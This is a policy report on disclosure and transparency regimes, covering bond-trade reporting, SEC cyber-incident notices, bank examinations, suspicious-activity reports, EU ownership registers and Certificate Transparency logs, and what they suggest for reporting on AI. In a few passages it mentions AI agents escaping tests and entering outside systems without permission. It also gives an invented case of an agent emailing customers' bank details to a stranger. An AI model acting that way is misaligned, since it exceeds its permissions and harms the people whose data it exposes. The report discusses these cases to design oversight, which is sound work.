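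The details are consistent with proprietary costs. Reporting was associated with lower profit margins and lower sales of products new to the market. Firms developed fewer innovations of their own but did not imitate less. Reporting also made it easier for firms to get financing, but not by enough to offset the loss.

The study can't show whether society ended up better or worse off. Its main measure comes from a survey that counts small improvements alongside major ones. The largest European firms had to report under every country's limits, so the shift towards them may reflect which firms were newly regulated rather than a natural advantage of size.

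Because the study covered smaller firms, it is weak evidence of what would happen if OpenAI or Google had to publish more. It better supports caution about extending detailed public reporting to small developers.

### TRACE: publishing bond trades with some details held back

Corporate bonds mostly trade over the counter. Before July 2002, an investor who wanted to sell one phoned a dealer and had little way of knowing whether another customer had just got a better price. The dealers' regulatory body, now called FINRA, then introduced the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE), which collects and publishes the price and size of trades.

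Dealers had to report trades in all eligible bonds from the start, but FINRA published them in stages. The timetable in Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013), in *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*, was as follows:

| Publication began | Bonds added |
|---|---|
| July 2002 | Investment-grade bonds (those judged fairly safe) from issues of at least $1 billion, and 50 riskier "high-yield" bonds |
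| March 2003 | Smaller issues rated A− or higher, followed in April by 120 bonds rated BBB |
| October 2004 | 9,558 more bonds |
| February 2005 | 3,016 more, many of them high-yield and rarely traded |

This was close to an ideal experiment for comparing regulator-only disclosure with public disclosure, because the regulator already held the records and the only thing that changed at each stage was whether the public could read them.

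#### What FINRA holds back

A dealer who buys $40 million of a bond usually plans to resell it. If other traders can see the size of the purchase, they know the dealer has a lot to sell and will offer less. FINRA therefore caps the sizes it publishes immediately. *Regulatory Notice 25-17* explains that a trade above $5 million in an investment-grade bond appears as "5MM+", and one above $1 million in a riskier bond as "1MM+". FINRA releases the full size six months after the end of the calendar quarter.

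If the dealer bought the $40 million of investment-grade bonds on 10 February 2026, it had to report the trade as soon as practicable and within 15 minutes. The public would have seen the price and a size of "5MM+" straight away, but the full $40 million only from the end of September. By then the dealer would probably have sold the bonds.

For the least active of the bonds added in February 2005, FINRA also delayed publishing trades of more than $1 million by two or four business days, depending on the bond's rating. It dropped this delay in January 2006 but has kept the size caps for more than twenty years. The SEC approved a one-minute limit for reporting trades in 2024, but FINRA abandoned the plan after firms raised concerns.

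#### What happened to costs and trading

Asquith and colleagues compared trading costs for bonds whose trades had just become public with costs for bonds whose trades FINRA still kept confidential. They measured these costs using round trips, in which a dealer buys a quantity of a bond, soon sells the same quantity, and earns the difference between the two prices.

Publication cut the cost of a round trip by 18.5% on average, and by 22.9% for the last group of bonds. For round trips that began and ended with a customer, the cost fell by $454, from an average of $2,562. The researchers estimate that the total saving was about $605 million a year and that dealers lost about $695 million a year in revenue.

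Trading did not increase, although supporters had also expected lower costs to attract more of it, especially from small investors. The total value of trading did not change significantly in any group, and the number of trades fell by 11.7% overall. In the last group, the number fell by 71.1%, almost entirely because there were fewer trades below $100,000, the size small investors make.

Dealers may have lost interest in small trades that no longer paid well. *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* found that dealers offered fewer and poorer services as trading costs fell. However, the dealers may not be much worse off. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market-making* (Schwert, 2021) found that their average profits on bonds fell by about 24%, but the risk they took fell by a similar amount.

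People who had no part in the published trades benefited too. *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2006) studied trades by insurance companies around the first stage. Trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds in the system and by 20% for bonds outside it, probably because investors could use the published prices to judge similar bonds. If so, publication helped both groups, and comparing them understates its benefit. Companies that issued new bonds also paid less to borrow. *Secondary Market Transparency and Corporate Bond Issuing Costs* (Brugler, Comerton-Forde and Martin, 2022) links TRACE to a fall of 0.14 percentage points in the extra interest on a typical issue, which would save $700,000 a year on a $500 million bond.

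An AI regulator could apply similar caps to compute records by publishing a range at once and the exact total later. The delay would need to be much longer than six months if the total revealed an efficient training method, because a rival could use the method for years.

### Four business days to report a cyberattack

A trade report is a few numbers that computers produce automatically. But a company that has just suffered a cyberattack has to write its report while still working out what happened, and the attacker may read it.

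A rule that the SEC adopted in July 2023 sets a four-day deadline for listed companies to publish a notice of a material cybersecurity incident. The deadline runs from when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, the notice must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company. The company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder the repair.

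Suppose attackers enter a company's network on Monday 2 March 2026, its staff discover the break-in a week later, and its lawyers conclude on Friday 20 March that the incident is material. The notice is due on Thursday 26 March, 24 days after the break-in. The company is not allowed to delay its decision unreasonably, but outsiders would find it hard to prove that it had.

#### The national-security delay

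The US Attorney General can postpone a notice by telling the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can add another 30, and a further 60 in extraordinary national-security cases. To delay publication further, the company would need an exemption from the SEC.

AT&T learned in April 2024 that someone had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in public disclosure in May and June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July. SIFMA's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* calls the route to a delay "narrow and complex". SIFMA lobbies for banks and brokers, but its criticism has some merit, because officials must judge the danger from incomplete information in the same few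 days that the company has to file.

The customers waited almost three months to learn that their records had been stolen. A delay that protects an investigation also leaves the people affected unaware, so an AI version of the rule should let a developer warn them privately while public notice is delayed.

#### The extortionists who filed a complaint

In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, which makes software for lenders, and demanded payment. When MeridianLink did not pay, the gang reported the company to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack.

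The complaint was wrong about the law. Most companies did not have to comply until 18 December 2023, according to Vaquill AI's *SEC cyber disclosure enforcement update*, and the four days would have run from MeridianLink's decision that the incident was material, not from the theft. But the gang had seen that criminals can threaten to report a victim for breaking a disclosure rule. That threat is strongest when the victim is already late, so filing on time removes most of it. Gangs like AlphV also threaten to publish the stolen data, with or without an SEC rule.

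#### The campaign to end the rule

In May 2025, SIFMA and four banking groups asked the SEC to withdraw its cybersecurity disclosure requirement (Free Writings & Perspectives, *SIFMA and Other Industry Groups Petition SEC for Rescission of Cybersecurity Disclosure*, 2025). One of their complaints was confusion about what belongs in a notice. Some companies had filed notices about incidents they did not consider material, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked them to use a different part of the form so that investors could tell these incidents from material ones.

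SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) cited that petition again in April. In July the rule was still in force, and the SEC planned to propose a broader reform of its disclosure requirements in the autumn, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*. One idea under discussion would let companies omit any immaterial information. That alone would change little here, since the rule already covers only material incidents.

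The banks do not object to all sharing of information about attacks. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that the same groups want Congress to keep a law that protects confidential sharing of information about threats. Banks also have to tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours. These private reports help defenders act sooner, but shareholders and customers never see them.

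### What bank examiners keep secret

Federal and state examiners visit banks, read loan files and question managers. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes. They also send the bank written findings on problems it has to correct, and mark the most serious as needing immediate attention. The regulator owns this information, and a bank may not reveal its rating or the findings to shareholders without permission. Formal enforcement orders are public, but regulators usually issue them late, if at all.

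The secrecy has two main purposes. It encourages bankers to speak openly to examiners, and it avoids published warnings that might frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits, so even a healthy one can fail if enough customers want their money on the same day.

#### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed on 10 March 2023. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (Barr, 2023) reports that this was about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main supervisor, published the review seven weeks after the failure, along with some of the confidential supervisory letters.

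The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose, but accounting rules let the bank record many of them at cost if it intended to keep them until they matured. The losses on these bonds appeared in a note to the accounts but did not reduce the bank's reported equity, the amount by which its assets exceeded its debts.

| Date | What examiners had found | What anyone could read |
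|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Six weaknesses in the bank's plans for a shortage of cash, two of them urgent | Deposits had roughly tripled in two years |
| May 2022 | Serious faults in the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit | Rising interest rates were reducing the value of the bank's bonds |
| August 2022 | Overall rating cut from 2 to 3 | Nothing about the rating |
| November 2022 | Unreliable modelling of interest-rate risk | Unrecorded bond losses of about $16 billion, roughly equal to equity |
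| February 2023 | Most of these problems still unsolved | Unrecorded losses of about $15 billion against equity of about $16 billion |

Examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's state regulator knew about the secret findings on Silicon Valley Bank, as did its directors and senior managers, but depositors and investors did not. However, the clearest warning of the loss that destroyed the bank was in its public accounts, and it appeared there no later than in the secret findings. Few readers acted on it. The bank's auditor, KPMG, approved the accounts two weeks before the bank failed.

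Barr found that the examiners had underestimated the problems and, when they did identify faults, had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. They were still preparing an enforcement agreement when the bank failed. Meanwhile, the bank's managers had changed the assumptions in their risk models so that the results looked better.

#### Whether publication would have saved it

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the day after that. Government insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and about 94% of the bank's deposits were above that limit.

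Publishing the downgrade in August 2022, or the interest-rate finding in November, could easily have started the same run several months earlier. Evidence from the Depression supports this fear. *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (Anbil, 2018) studied banks unexpectedly named on published lists of borrowers from a government lender in 1932. These banks lost 5% to 7% more deposits than borrowers left off the lists.

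Publication in November 2021 might have worked better. Interest rates were still close to zero, the bonds had lost little value, and the findings were about planning, not losses. Shareholders could have pressed the managers to hold more cash or protect the bank against higher rates. But they may also have ignored the findings, as they later ignored the note in the accounts.

American regulators have published alarming bank test results safely when the government had capital ready for the banks. In May 2009 they released the results of tests on the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, so depositors had little reason to withdraw their money.

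As a compromise, regulators could publish any serious finding that a bank had not corrected after a year. This would give managers a strong reason to fix the problem, but depositors might leave a struggling bank on the known publication date, and an examiner might hesitate to write the finding at all. It would be safer to publish the whole record after a bank fails, as the Federal Reserve did. That comes too late for the bank's customers but lets the public judge the supervisors.

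Publishing an AI flaw before it is fixed can do similar damage, but an AI developer can usually fix its problem more easily than a bank can. It can often block an attack or withdraw a model within days, while Silicon Valley Bank could not have replaced $16 billion that quickly. Long secrecy is therefore harder to justify for most AI flaws than for bank examinations.

#### Leaks from the regulators, and fewer findings

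The security of confidential records depends on the office that keeps them. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that intruders had been reading its staff's e-mails, some of which contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Regulators have since promised to tell banks within 72 hours if bank data leaks from the regulators' own systems. Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that nobody can enforce this promise, whereas the banks' own 36-hour deadline is binding.

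Examiners will probably also write fewer findings. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes a final rule from the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) that raises the threshold for formal criticism. The rule should spare banks some trivial complaints. But because the findings are secret, outsiders will have trouble telling whether examiners are overlooking serious problems or have only stopped recording minor ones.

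Two of the banks that failed in 2023 faced weaker oversight of what they told investors than most public companies do, according to *GAO flags disclosure gaps exposed by 2023 bank failures* (Williams, 2026). Silicon Valley Bank was not one of them, because its parent company filed its accounts with the SEC in the usual way.

### More suspicious-activity reports than anyone can use

Banks must also report customers they suspect of money laundering or other crimes. They send these suspicious-activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, generally within 30 days, and must not tell the customer. FinCEN and law enforcement agencies can search the reports, but the public cannot.

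FinCEN, which has about 300 staff, received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. At 20 minutes each, reading them all once would take about 850 people working full time for a year.

*Getting to Effectiveness* (Bank Policy Institute, 2018) surveyed 19 banks, which had reviewed about 16 million automatic alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led law enforcement to follow up with the bank. The share of reports that investigators use is probably higher, because they can use a report without contacting the bank and the institute is a banking lobby group, but most reports still seem to attract little attention.

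Banks file many reports of suspicious activity because a regulator can fine them for failing to report a customer who turns out to be a criminal, while an unnecessary report costs them almost nothing. A cautious compliance officer therefore files a report whenever there is doubt.

In 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists wrote about more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports, covering about $2 trillion in transactions. They found that large banks had often reported customers as suspicious and kept moving their money. The leak exposed people whom no court had convicted, since a report records only a suspicion. It also gave the public its first broad view of how little effect the reports had had.

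AI near-miss reports could have the same problem. If a state fined developers for every near miss they failed to report and accepted unlimited trivial reports, developers would have their own models draft thousands of them. It would help to require reports only for a narrow set of events and to tell developers which reports someone had used, feedback that banks seldom get.

### What AI reporting still lacks

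Financial records are useful to outsiders largely because companies measure the same things in the same way. American accounting standards specify when a sale counts as revenue, so an investor can compare two companies from their accounts. AI developers have no such standards for most of what they report. The EU's form allows two developers to give different compute totals for identical training runs. If a thousand agents break the same rule, one developer might report one incident and another might report a thousand.

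A listed American company must also hire an independent auditor to check its accounts. The auditor must be licensed, follow published standards and undergo inspections by a public board. An auditor who disagrees with the accounts can say so in the published opinion, and the company cannot remove the objection. If the company dismisses the auditor, it must announce the change and disclose any recent disagreement. METR and Redwood Research had none of these protections when they investigated OpenAI's agents.

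Silicon Valley Bank shows the limits of standards and audits. Its accounts followed the rules and its auditor approved them, but the rules kept a $15 billion loss out of the figure most readers look at first. An AI standard that counted only harmful incidents could similarly mislead readers by omitting agents' harmless escapes from tests.

Regulators could still begin with a few figures that leave little room for interpretation. One would be the number of times a developer's agents entered an outside system without permission per million hours of operation, with a common rule for counting agents that act together. An outside auditor could check the entries and the hours against the logs, and the developer could publish the rate without revealing how its agents work.

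## Registers of company owners before and after the 2022 EU court ruling

Published accounts show what a company earns but may not show who ends up with the money. A beneficial-ownership register names the people who ultimately own or control a company, even through other companies. In the EU, a beneficial owner is usually someone with at least 25% of the shares or votes, but a person who controls the company in another way also counts.

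Suppose Maria Novak owns all of a Cypriot company, which owns 60% of a Czech builder. The builder's list of shareholders shows the Cypriot company but not Novak, while its entry in the register of company owners should name her. Under rules the EU adopted in 2018, anyone could see at least her name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the nature and size of her stake. The rules did not require the entry to show her home address or what the builder was worth.

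### Why the EU opened the registers

The EU first required registers of company owners in 2015. Public authorities could read them freely, and banks and lawyers could use them to check their customers. Anyone else had to show a "legitimate interest", which the law did not define. Open Ownership's *Striking a balance* found that investigative journalists and campaign groups either could not get access or faced procedures too restrictive for them to use the data effectively.

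In 2016 the Panama Papers, a leak of records on about 214,000 offshore entities, linked more than 140 politicians and officials to hidden companies. Two years later the EU dropped the requirement that readers show a legitimate interest. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), legislators expected open access to let journalists and campaign groups examine the records, help businesses find out whom they were dealing with, and make criminals fear exposure. Countries could charge readers a fee, make them register, and hide the entry of an owner who faced a disproportionate risk of kidnapping, blackmail or similar harm.

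Outsiders soon used open registers. In 2018 campaigners used Slovakia's register to identify the Czech prime minister as the beneficiary of a large agricultural company, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). Luxembourg opened its register in 2019. In the OpenLux investigation, the investigative journalism network OCCRP and its partners traced Luxembourg firms to criminals and corrupt politicians.

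In 2020, for the first time, Luxembourg removed more companies from its books than it added. Transparency International EU links this to the new register of company owners. Some owners probably left to avoid publicity, but companies may also have closed because of the pandemic.

Outside readers also find mistakes. The campaign group Global Witness searched the UK's public register in 2018 and found about 4,000 owners listed as under two years old. An official who looks up one company at a time would probably not notice how common such errors are.

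### The Court's test, step by step

The 2022 ruling arose from two requests to Luxembourg Business Registers, which runs the register, to hide ownership details from the public. One came from the owner of a Luxembourg real-estate company, whom the court papers call WM, and the other from a company called Sovim. The registry refused, both sued, and the Luxembourg court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the 2018 rule was valid.

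The case turned on Articles 7 and 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protect private life and personal data. Neither right is absolute. A law can limit them if it passes a series of tests, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022) summarises how public access fared:

| Question | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Does public access interfere with these rights? | Yes, seriously: an unlimited number of people can learn about an owner's finances, then keep and spread the data |
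| Does the interference have a basis in law and leave the core of the rights intact? | Yes |
| Does it serve an aim of general interest? | Yes, preventing money laundering and terrorist financing |
| Does it help to achieve that aim? | Yes |
| Is it strictly necessary? | No |
| Do the benefits justify the harm? | No |

To decide whether public access was necessary, the Court compared it with the 2015 rule, which let people read the register if they could show a legitimate interest. Journalists, anti-money-laundering campaign groups, and people about to do business with a company could all show one, so they could read the register without the EU opening it to everyone. The European Commission objected that a legitimate interest was hard to define, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to admit the whole public.

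On the last question, the Court found no extra benefit large enough to offset the greater intrusion. It regarded the fight against money laundering as mainly a job for authorities and banks, which had access anyway. DLA Piper's *A blow to corporate transparency but a win for privacy* (2022) identifies another defect in the law, which set a minimum but no maximum for what countries had to publish. The Court declared public access invalid on 22 November 2022, but countries still had to keep their registers.

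The Court also refused to treat openness as an aim in itself. According to Access Info (2022), it reasoned that transparency helps citizens hold public bodies to account, whereas these registers concern private owners. Journalists and campaign groups could still claim access because their work contributes to the aim that the Court did accept.

### Objections to the ruling

Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, who advised the Court on the case, had considered the risk to owners limited. According to Allioui (2026), in *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection*, he reasoned that readers could not search by a person's name and that a person's investments reveal only part of their wealth. The OpenLux investigation weakens the first reason, because its journalists had copied the register and made it searchable by owner, and a blackmailer could have done the same.

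It is harder to answer the objection that the Court compared public access with a system that had already failed. Legitimate-interest access is a poor substitute for public access if journalists cannot use it in practice, however well it protects privacy. Comsure adds that the Court did not consider the public's role in finding errors, but doubts that doing so would have changed the result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since applied the same reasoning to ordinary shareholders. Seventeen minority shareholders challenged a Latvian law that put their names, identity numbers, contact details and holdings online, where anyone could download them in bulk anonymously. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), the Court found that minority shareholders' details did not help protect people who deal with the company, and that giving access only to people with a legitimate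 interest would be enough to combat money laundering and enforce sanctions.

Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, complains that several countries had published such data for decades without evidence of misuse. He quotes the judges' reply that it does not matter whether the people concerned "have been inconvenienced in any way". A government therefore can't defend a public register of individuals just by showing that nobody has been harmed so far.

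### Access lost after 2022

Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers the day after the 2022 ruling, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *EU Court of Justice decision to “invalidate” transparency in beneficial ownership*. Transparency International EU says at least eight countries suspended public access immediately, shutting out journalists and campaign groups too. The law firm Elvinger Hoss Prussen reports that in Luxembourg even professionals legally required to check their customers temporarily lost access, because they had relied on the public website.

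Other countries restricted or closed theirs later. France restricted access on 31 July 2024, and Estonia did so on 10 July 2026. Czechia closed its public register completely in December 2025, according to Kyckr, a company that sells business data.

Transparency International EU says fourteen countries formally kept their registers public after the ruling, but readers often had to pass identity checks, pay fees or download records one at a time. Many of these obstacles were already common before 2022, so the ruling did not cause all of the difficulty in using the registers.

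### How readers now show a legitimate interest

A 2024 directive clarifies who has a legitimate interest in seeing the registers, which the 2015 law left vague. It presumes that journalists, campaign groups and academics have one if their work concerns money laundering, the crimes that produce the money, or terrorist financing. Once approved, they can search the whole register. Others, such as someone considering a deal with a company, can ask about particular cases. Transparency International UK's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II* (2026) counts 11 categories of reader in all, including foreign authorities.

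The office that runs the register has 12 working days to decide on an application. Approval lasts for a set period, and other EU countries must recognise it. Readers should also get details of past owners. An investigator may need these to find out who controlled a company when it won a contract.

An owner can ask who has looked at their entry. The directive lets the register reveal the occupation of journalists and campaigners but not their identity, so an owner might learn only that a journalist had looked. Without that protection, a search could warn a criminal and expose the person investigating him. Transparency International UK warns that investigators may face this risk in Jersey and the Isle of Man, which are planning their own systems outside the EU. Guernsey has confirmed it will not reveal applicants' data.

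In 2025 Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* tested the access that 14 EU countries already offered. The results varied widely:

| Country | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sweden | Immediate access, free |
| Belgium | An answer in under a week |
| France, Austria | Access after about 20 days |
| Spain | The login failed; the group's Spanish branch got access after about six months |
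| Ireland | Refusal, because the request did not link the company to a convicted person or to assets in a high-risk country |
| Hungary | Refusal, after four months |
| Germany | No answer to a request sent in March |

Ireland's condition is especially unhelpful, because a journalist may need the owner's name to find out whether the company is linked to a convicted person. Most of the countries also granted access one company at a time, which suits a reader who already suspects a company but not one who wants to find every company a suspect owns. Nearly all the online portals required an EU or national electronic identity, which kept out most foreign reporters.

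The directive should remove many of these obstacles, but few countries met its deadline of 10 July 2026. In September the European Commission sent formal letters to 18 of the EU's 27 members. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, found that only Austria had brought new access rules into force by 25 November. Greece had passed a law but not yet opened its access route, and he could find no new steps by 11 countries. The letters concern complete new laws, so a country that received one may still offer some access, as France and Luxembourg do.

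### Britain's open register and America's closed one

The UK has let anyone read its register since 2016. The EU Charter does not bind British courts, though DLA Piper notes that an owner could bring a similar challenge under the European Convention on Human Rights. Publishing ownership can create security risks, but RUSI's *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era* argues that open registers also help national security. It describes how the body that manages China's foreign reserves used seven companies in the British Virgin Islands and 28 in Luxembourg to buy stakes in European businesses, including gas distributors, which is the kind of security risk that published ownership can reveal.

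Knobel supports public registers but concedes that even the British one does not work well. Owners can vote and collect dividends whether or not the register names them, so they have little reason to be truthful unless they fear a penalty. Outsiders can spot an owner listed as two years old, but only the registrar can correct the entry or punish whoever filed it.

The United States chose a confidential database for government use. Companies began reporting to it in January 2024 under the Corporate Transparency Act. Officials had estimated that the rule would cover about 32.6 million entities, according to Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement*. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026, and FinCEN said it would delete what Americans had already reported.

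Foreign companies registered to do business in an American state must still report their owners, but only those who are not American. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) points out that banks must still identify the people behind their business customers. To get that information, an investigator would first have to know which bank a company used.

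Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports their argument that the Treasury cannot exempt nearly everyone Congress meant to cover. Confidentiality did not protect the American register, because its opponents objected to the burden on small businesses and to federal power over them. Confidentiality may also have left the register with fewer defenders, since no journalist had used the register to expose a crime.

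### The same test on two AI records

In the invented Halden Freight incident, an AI agent emailed customers' bank details to a stranger after the company had switched off human approval. Suppose an EU law created a public register of such incidents, and each entry named the manager who had switched off approval.

Publishing the name would probably be a serious interference, because future employers could find it and copies would remain after any correction. Preventing AI incidents is an aim of general interest, and publishing names might make other managers more careful. But customers and engineers need to know that approval was off, and the manager's name adds little to that. The regulator could also give the name to investigators privately, so the law would probably fail the test of strict necessity. Publishing the manager's job title would be less intrusive, though colleagues could still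 identify the manager if only one person held that job.

Suppose a second public register lists training runs by developer, model, month and compute band, naming companies but no individuals. In a 2010 case about farm subsidies, the Court held that a company can rely on Articles 7 and 8 to challenge such publication only if its official name identifies a person. Larkfield AI, the invented developer of Halden's agent, could not use the argument that succeeded for WM, but a one-person consultancy named after its owner might be able to.

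Larkfield could instead invoke its freedom to conduct a business or the protection of its trade secrets. The law would still have to be proportionate, but the Court generally gives legislators more room to restrict business freedom than to publish personal data. Publishing a compute band would be easier to defend than publishing exact chip numbers, which reveal more to rivals and add little for most readers. The company register could be upheld even if it cost Larkfield millions in lost advantage, whereas a manager could defeat a register that publishes personal data without proving any loss. The EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems is easier to defend for the same reason, as far as its entries describe companies and public bodies.

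Some people's names would be harder to keep private. EU company law already makes directors' names public so that outsiders know who can act for a company. A legislator could similarly justify publishing the name of the executive who signs a developer's safety report, since that person speaks for the company.

Agent transcripts are better suited to legitimate-interest access, because the people in them can often be identified even after their names are removed. A regulator could approve safety researchers and journalists to search the whole collection, since someone looking for a recurring fault can't list the relevant incidents in advance. The regulator should also keep readers' identities from the developers, who might otherwise refuse to work with a critical researcher again.

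## Certificate Transparency: public logs that anyone can check

The EU now requires most readers of its ownership registers to show a legitimate interest. But anyone may read the lists in Certificate Transparency without giving a reason. This system publishes lists of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Each list is a transparency log, which means operators can only add entries and outsiders can detect a changed or deleted one. In 2026 several research groups proposed similar logs for AI agents.

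### Website certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server sends a certificate containing the site's name and a public key, which the browser uses to set up an encrypted connection. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that whoever asked for it controls the site. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities they trust.

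Any authority on that list can normally sign a certificate for any website. There are hundreds of them, and *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) calls each one a "single point of failure". A bank that picks a careful authority is still exposed to the mistakes of a careless one in another country.

The failure of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, became the standard example. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) traced the break-in for the Dutch government. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issue certificates on 1 July, and created the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, but it missed one that covered Google's sites. Attackers used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet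 addresses, 95% of them in Iran, and may have read people's e-mail and collected their passwords.

Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) says DigiNotar kept the breach secret. The company admitted it only after someone in Iran got a browser warning while logging in to Gmail and posted about it on a forum. The rogue certificate became public on 28 August, seven weeks after the intruder issued the first one.

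The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out more, because DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them. Software makers had to block every certificate DigiNotar had issued, and the company went bankrupt.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) sets out Google's response. The design puts every certificate on a public list, so that website owners can look for any issued for their sites that they did not request. It does not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate.

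### A four-entry tree by hand

The logs rely on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length number. Certificate Transparency uses SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

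A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many files into a single hash, called the root. The log operator hashes each certificate, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until only the root is left.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses toy hashes from 0 to 99. Certificates A, B, C and D have the hashes 12, 45, 30 and 81. The combined hash of two hashes is the last two digits of (3 × left hash) + (7 × right hash).

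- A and B: 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, which gives 51.
- C and D: 3 × 30 + 7 × 81 = 657, which gives 57.
- The two results: 3 × 51 + 7 × 57 = 552, which gives a root of 52.

If someone alters certificate C and its hash becomes 31, the root changes to 73. The operator regularly signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. This signed tree head commits the operator to the whole list.

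An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the list. A reader who has a copy of C and the signed root of 52 needs only two more numbers, 81 and 51. The reader hashes C to get 30, combines it with 81 to get 57, then combines 51 with 57 to get 52. This matches the signed root, so the reader has confirmed that C is in the tree without downloading A, B or D.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose yesterday's log held A, B and C, and its root was 63. The operator sends the reader 51, 30 and 81. The first two give yesterday's root (3 × 51 + 7 × 30 = 363, which ends in 63), and all three give today's root of 52. With real hashes, an operator who had swapped B for another certificate overnight could not find numbers that produced both roots.

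The proofs stay small because each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 960 bytes |

A phone could check one certificate against a log of about a billion using less data than a short e-mail. A consistency proof for the same log needs at most 31 hashes.

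### The signed promise that browsers demand

Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to a log. The log's operator immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, typically up to 24 hours. The authority usually puts the timestamp inside the final certificate. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require two timestamps, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days, and reject certificates without them.

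Under this rule, today's Chrome would refuse the Google certificate that DigiNotar's intruder issued unless he had logged it, and if he had, Google could have found it within about a day.

The browser checks only the signature on the promise. It does not ask the log operator for an inclusion proof, because the request would reveal which site the person was visiting and slow the connection. Someone else therefore has to check that operators keep their promises.

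### One log, two lists

An operator could break the promise by signing a timestamp and never adding the certificate. A more elaborate fraud would be to keep two lists. For example, a log operator working with DigiNotar's intruder could show internet users in Iran a list that contains the rogue Google certificate and show Google a list without it. Each list would have a valid signed root and grow consistently from day to day, so neither the users nor Google would see anything wrong.

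Programs called monitors help catch this. A monitor downloads every entry in a log, rebuilds the tree and compares its root with the one the operator signed. Each time the operator signs a new root, the monitor fetches the new entries and checks that the old list is intact. Two monitors can also compare roots with each other. If one has a signed root of 52 and the other a signed root of 73 for the same four-entry log, the operator has cheated, and the two signatures prove it to everyone else.

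Laurie and his co-authors called this comparison gossip but left the method for exchanging roots to a later document. They expected readers to detect a split list promptly. Treitz tested the design with software that searches for attacks on security protocols and found that basic Certificate Transparency can reliably identify who is responsible for a false certificate only if the log operator is honest.

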